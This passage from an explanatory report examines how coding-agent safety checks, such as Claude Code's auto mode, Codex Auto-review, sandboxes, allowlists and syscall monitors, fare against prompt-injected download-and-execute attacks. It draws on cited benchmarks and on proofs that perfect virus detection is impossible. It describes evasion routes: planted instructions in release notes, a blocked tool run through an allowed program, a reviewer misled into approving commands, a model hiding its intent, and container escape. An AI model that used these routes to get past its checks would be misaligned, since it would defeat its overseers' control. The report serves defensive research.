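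In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar weakness with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that comes with the project. The tool also deletes or overwrites a file that the user needs. Each task is paired with another that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% in the researchers' own agent software with no check. Auto mode was not too strict, since it blocked the necessary command in only 3.9% of the tasks' harmless counterparts. It missed dangers because almost nothing in the commands indicated them. In a separate collection of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no check.

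These results concern auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic's customers use. Wu and colleagues ran the real Claude Code software, but with an open Chinese model as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. The sandbox had no network access, so no download could succeed during the tests.

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to download code from the internet and run it, as Willison reported later that month. The default block on downloading and executing code can therefore fail, though one demonstration doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary use. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

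### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's check begins with a sandbox instead of a list of risky actions. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. Nobody reviews what it does within these limits. When it needs to go beyond them, it asks for permission, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user.

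An ordinary download-and-execute command would normally reach the reviewer because it needs network access, so encoding it in Base64 doesn't avoid review, though the reviewer still has to work out what the command does. A user can lose this protection by writing a broad rule that lets a download tool run outside the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises against such rules.

The reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up more information, as long as it changes nothing. The extra information should help it identify what a command will affect, but also exposes it to planted instructions and the agent's own arguments.

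If the reviewer refuses an action, it returns its reason and an instruction to find a safer method or ask the user, and not to seek the same result by another route. The software interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer reviews the retry too.

Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer method in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

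OpenAI published these results in April 2026:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Artificial cases of overreach | 90.3% refused |
| Artificial prompt injections | 99.3% refused |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | At least one action refused in 96.1% of sessions |

The 99.1% figure is how often the reviewer agreed with users. It is a good measure of convenience but a weaker one of accuracy, because users also approve dangerous requests.

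The prompt-injection result is the closest to our subject because one of its three attack categories was remote code execution, in which attackers get a machine to run code they chose. A download-and-execute command is one way to do this. OpenAI combined that category with two kinds of data theft, so the rate for remote code execution alone isn't public, and the post doesn't mention encoded commands. Including further categories, such as destructive deletions, lowered the result to 90.2%, though the researchers considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

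In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer. The check made a clear difference because the model alone had resisted fewer attacks than Claude. The 5.83% success rate is still much higher than a 99.3% refusal rate might suggest, but the attacks were different, and some may never have produced a request for the reviewer to judge. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

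Yang and colleagues found another weakness in the reviewer by examining its ratings of how clearly the user had authorised each action and how risky the action was. After the researchers had stated the limits, it correctly rated most out-of-scope actions low on authorisation. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. The reviewer would be more likely to block a download-and-execute command if it rated the command high-risk, which depends on whether it recognises what the command downloads.

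OpenAI's researchers report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. The researchers also say the reviewer can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or act entirely within the sandbox.

### Do built-in protections change the outcome?

Coding agents have protections besides these reviewers, such as lists of forbidden commands. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the protections in 40 coding agents and tested six of the agents, including Claude Code and Codex. About half of the protections confirmed to exist were off by default.

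The researchers wrote 23 programming tasks and planted harmful instructions in the surrounding files, tools and web services. They ran 2,500 trials, switching one protection on or off at a time. They then checked which of the attacker's aims the agent had carried out and how many of the user's requirements it had met.

The first comparison was between having a language model answer requests for approval and approving everything automatically. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, automatic approval here involved no reviewer. Attackers achieved 29.2% of their aims with the reviewer and 95.6% without it. But the agents also met fewer of the user's requirements with the reviewer, 77.1% compared with 95.4%.

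Results varied widely between assistants. In Qwen Code, the reviewer stopped every attack, but the agent met only half of the user's requirements. In Codex, the agent met 95.4% of the requirements, but the attackers achieved 81.7% of their aims.

The next table shows the other protections. Each had its own tasks, so the rows don't rank them against one another.

| Protection | Attackers' aims achieved, off → on | User's requirements met, off → on |
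|---|---|---|
| Blocking network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on which files the agent can reach | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
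| Filter for planted instructions (one agent only) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

The list of forbidden commands did very well, but the researchers knew which commands their attacks needed, and a real attacker could choose others. The list of allowed commands was less effective, partly because an allowed program can sometimes run a forbidden one. In one trial, the software blocked a harmful checking tool, but the agent then ran it through an allowed program. The agent had already finished the user's task and didn't need the tool.

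The same kind of protection can also work better in one product than in another. Limits on file access reduced the attackers' success rate from 100% to zero in Codex, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code.

In these tests, every agent ran on GLM-5.2, an open model, and the reviewer was Qwen3.8-27B. The figures don't measure auto mode or Auto-review, because none of Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models were used. A model that resists planted instructions better would probably have followed fewer of them.

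Unlike most tests of auto mode, this one definitely included download-and-execute attacks. In one task, the project's release notes contained an instruction to download a helper program that deleted backups when it ran. In another, the notes described downloading and running outside code as a routine check before release. Zhu and colleagues report results for each protection rather than each attack, so we don't know how often these two attacks succeeded. They don't mention encoding the commands.

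A third task shows why blocking the network prevented so much useful work. The user wanted Claude Code to repair a project's list of packages, which meant downloading the packages, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. With the network blocked, the attack failed in all ten trials, but the agent also couldn't download the packages the user needed.

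## What can no reading of the command reveal?

Even a check that could undo every encoding and understand every shell command perfectly would lack information it needs. A download-and-execute command doesn't contain the program it runs. The harm may also come from several commands together, or depend on what the user has agreed to.

### The program is somewhere else

Monperrus (2026) points out in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* that a script passed straight from a server to a shell is not saved to disk before it runs, so neither the agent nor the developer can inspect it or compare it with a known copy. Whoever controls the server can also send different scripts to different visitors, so a check that visits the address may not receive the same file as the user's machine.

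The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* reports a 2026 demonstration by researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform for generative AI. They showed that Claude Code could run an attacker's command while setting up a project whose files contained no malicious code, because the set-up fetched the command from elsewhere.

The content at an address can also change after a check has approved it. Suppose a check approves an installer on Monday and an attacker takes over the server on Tuesday. The command is still the same, but it now installs malware. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

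*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on how coding agents run code, lists only two papers on this problem. One is Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025), which covers a different subject from Cartagena and Teixeira's similarly titled paper. Lilienthal and Hong tested agents on 66 tasks in which something could change between the agent's check and its next action. They tried rewriting the prompt, monitoring for changes, and merging the check and the action into one tool. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with this weakness from 12% to 8%. Liu and colleagues say that CARE doesn't replace protection against it.

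### Why no detector can be perfect

A check could avoid some of these problems by downloading the program itself and reading it before it runs. But in the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that even a complete copy of a program isn't always enough. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, considered viruses, which are programs that infect other programs with copies of themselves. His argument assumes that a perfect detector exists and shows that this leads to a contradiction:

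1. Suppose somebody has written a detector that can read any program, always finishes, and always correctly answers whether the program is a virus.
2. Somebody else writes a new program that includes this detector. When the program starts, it runs the detector on its own code.
3. If the detector answers "virus", the program does nothing. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects another program.
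4. So if the answer is "virus", the program infects nothing, and the answer is wrong.
5. If the answer is "not a virus", the program infects something, and the answer is wrong again.

Whichever answer the detector gives is wrong, so a perfect detector can't exist. Improving the detector doesn't solve this, because somebody can write the same kind of program around the improved version.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans reaches the same conclusion from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. If we take any program, prevent it from changing real files, and add an infection step at the end, the combined program is a virus only if the original part finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine which programs finish, which Turing proved no program can do.

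Evans notes that a more general result, Rice's theorem, extends the problem from viruses to any non-trivial question about what a program does. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other malware analysis tasks, such as detecting whether a program will unpack and run hidden code, or will misbehave only when something triggers it.

These proofs rule out a detector that always finishes and classifies every possible program correctly. They don't establish how often a detector will be given a program that defeats it. A useful detector can classify nearly all the programs that people actually run correctly, and its developers can choose which kind of error to accept. A detector can also leave the decision to a person when it can't decide. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses.

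For an encoded download-and-execute command, the absence of the downloaded program is probably a bigger obstacle than Cohen's result, which assumes that the detector has the whole program. The command itself is often short and simple once decoded.

### Harm in several steps

A check that examines one command at a time can miss harm that several commands cause together. Liu and colleagues place such sequences outside CARE's scope. Their examples include separate commands that download a file, make it executable and run it, as well as gradual data theft and changes to the machine that affect later commands. CARE examines every step but keeps no memory of earlier ones. Each step may also be a normal part of installing software.

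A check that can read the whole session is more likely to recognise a dangerous command. It could notice that the file an agent is about to run came from an unfamiliar site ten minutes earlier. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes benchmarks that score complete sessions for this reason, and they include risks that no single message reveals. A check that read the full record perfectly could overcome much of this limit. However, the record may contain text that an attacker planted, which is why Anthropic doesn't show tool results to auto mode's classifier.

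### What the user agreed to

Even complete knowledge of a program may not settle whether it is malicious. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements in web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker the user wanted, or software the user knowingly accepted in exchange for a free service.

The same is true of an agent's commands. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets rules for judging whether a user authorised an action. An agent that proposes to publish a software package may do so if the user replies "go ahead". The same command would be unauthorised if the user had only asked a question and the agent published the package before the user could respond.

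*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as a problem of authorisation rather than capability. Users rarely list what an agent must not do, so the agent has to infer the limits. Auto mode's classifier has to infer them too, and most of the misses Anthropic examined happened because it wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

More facts about the machine don't establish whether a command is permitted. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same 227 actions with different amounts of information. The table shows the share of out-of-scope actions the models missed.

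| Information given to the model | Original request | Request with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the agent's tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool results | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus each target's current details, such as its owner | 59% | 1% |

With the original requests, the extra information made almost no difference overall. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the user has limited the job to their own files. Once the request stated the limits, the models could use the extra information, and they missed almost nothing.

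*Overeager Coding Agents* warns that stating the limits in a test makes the task easier, because the agent only has to match its actions against the text. The low figures in the last column therefore don't show that models can infer unstated limits.

### Verifying the download

Other measures can supply some of the information missing from the command. The simplest is to save the script and read it before running it. Monperrus wrote a small add-on for Claude Code that parses each command into a syntax tree, blocks any that pass a download straight to a shell, and tells the agent to save and inspect the script first. In a test, the add-on blocked all five dangerous variants and allowed both harmless commands, but seven commands are too few to estimate its error rates. It would also block the usual command for running Rust's official installer.

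If the agent saves the script, it can run the same copy it has read, even if the server later changes the content. But the script may download something else when it runs, and nothing guarantees that anyone will read the saved copy carefully. Monperrus says that saving the script makes attacks harder but doesn't solve the problem of running untrusted code.

A checksum is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. With a secure method, even a one-character change to the file produces a different checksum. The publisher posts the checksum, and the user's computer calculates its own and compares the two to confirm that it has received the right file. Monperrus notes that publishers rarely provide checksums for such scripts. An attacker who controls the page with the checksum can replace it along with the file.

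A digital signature (unrelated to signature rules) protects better than a checksum against a hijacked server. The publisher creates it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. An attacker who takes over the download server can't produce a valid signature for a new file without the secret key. Neither a checksum nor a signature shows that a program is harmless, since a dishonest publisher can sign malware.

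These measures also depend on software that makes the comparison correctly. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI handled pinned plugins, which are add-ons fixed to one exact version. The owner of a plugin's code repository could replace the pinned version with malicious code without the user clicking anything.

### Limiting what the program can reach

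A sandbox limits the damage without anyone having to predict what a program will do. In the proof, Evans uses this idea by sending the program's changes to temporary copies of files instead of the real ones. The limits apply to a program nobody has read and to every step in a sequence. But a sandbox doesn't block an unwanted action that its limits allow, such as deleting a file in the project folder.

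Blocking the network is especially effective against download-and-execute commands, because they can't fetch anything without it. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, it stopped almost every attack but also interfered with useful work. The share of requirements that Claude Code met in their package-repair task fell from 96% to 76%, although in one example the repaired project still passed all four local tests.

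*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in two sets of tests, one of 110 runs and one of 300. In one scenario, an agent had to upload a status report while a planted instruction told it to include a secret. A restrictive sandbox prevented all observed harm, but harmless work succeeded in only 6 of 8 cases in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second.

The researchers then let a program outside the sandbox send requests to approved services. The uploads worked again, but the approved service also received secrets, so approving the destination isn't enough to control what the agent sends there. A filter that looked for complete lines containing secrets allowed all the harmless work, though two attacks in the larger set got past it.

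A network allowlist, which permits connections only to named sites, is less disruptive than blocking all network access. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes sandboxes that have no network access where possible. When a task needs packages, the sandbox connects through a proxy that allows only selected package registries. The proxy inspects each request inside the encrypted connection, so a rule can allow one part of a site and block another.

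Simpler proxies can inspect only a request's destination. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) notes that allowing a domain through such a proxy gives access to the whole service. This is a serious gap for sites like GitHub, which host both ordinary software and malware. Even a package registry can supply more than a developer intended. *Avalon-M1* reports that in some programming tasks, the public registry for the Go language would serve later versions of the project the agent was working on.

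Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how such restrictions affected ordinary work. They ran 12 models, each with its own agent software, on 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest policy allowed connections to about 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the model, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

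The allowlist probably caused only a small part of the drop in success. On the 82 tasks that the researchers showed were still possible under the strictest policy, agents succeeded 72.5% of the time with no restrictions. Removing administrator rights alone reduced this to 66.9%, and adding all the other restrictions reduced it only to 65.1%. The reference solutions for 36 of the 89 tasks needed the network, but the network limits alone made only one task impossible. For the others, an allowed site offered the same software or an equivalent.

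The effect on cost may be larger. Runs that hit the network limits averaged 10.5 refused connections. In two tasks that the researchers studied closely, the median cost roughly tripled, mostly because agents built workarounds, such as compiling tools from source code. The agents received no explanation of the policy, so clearer refusals might save some of this effort. *Avalon-M1*'s proxy gives a reason each time it refuses a request. Davidovich and colleagues measured only the burden of the restrictions, not how well they stop attacks.

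Sandboxes can also fail. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* that a capable agent may escape from a container, a common type of sandbox, through a configuration mistake or a flaw in the underlying software.

### Watching the program run

A program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A monitor can record these calls, and the record can show what a downloaded program did even if nobody saw its code.

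King and colleagues recorded 4,047 agent sessions covering 17 kinds of threat. For each session, they kept the system calls, the user's prompt, the tool descriptions and the agent's messages. They then tested ten detectors on the system calls alone, on the other records alone, and on both together.

The system calls were useful by themselves, but combining them with the agent's messages generally worked better than using either alone. Each record exposed some attacks that the other didn't show clearly. For example, a tampered tool can read passwords and send them to an attacker while the agent's messages describe only routine work. The system calls would show the tool opening the password file and connecting to the network.

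False alarms may still be a problem, because harmless work involves the same system calls as attacks. On the most informative measures, a typical malicious session looked the same as a typical harmless one, and only the extreme values separated them. The test also counted a session as malicious only when the attack's effect appeared in the recorded evidence, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would catch attacks that leave no such trace.

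The detectors judged each session after it had ended. A company could use the result to replace stolen passwords or clean an infected machine, but not to stop the program's first actions. Other monitors can block actions while a program runs, if somebody has defined which ones to forbid.

Cohen argued that detecting viruses by their behaviour can't be perfect either, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. Evans, however, sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that watches programs and disrupts known malicious behaviour couldn't be perfect. The difficulty, he writes, is defining malicious behaviour precisely enough to stop it without also stopping useful work.
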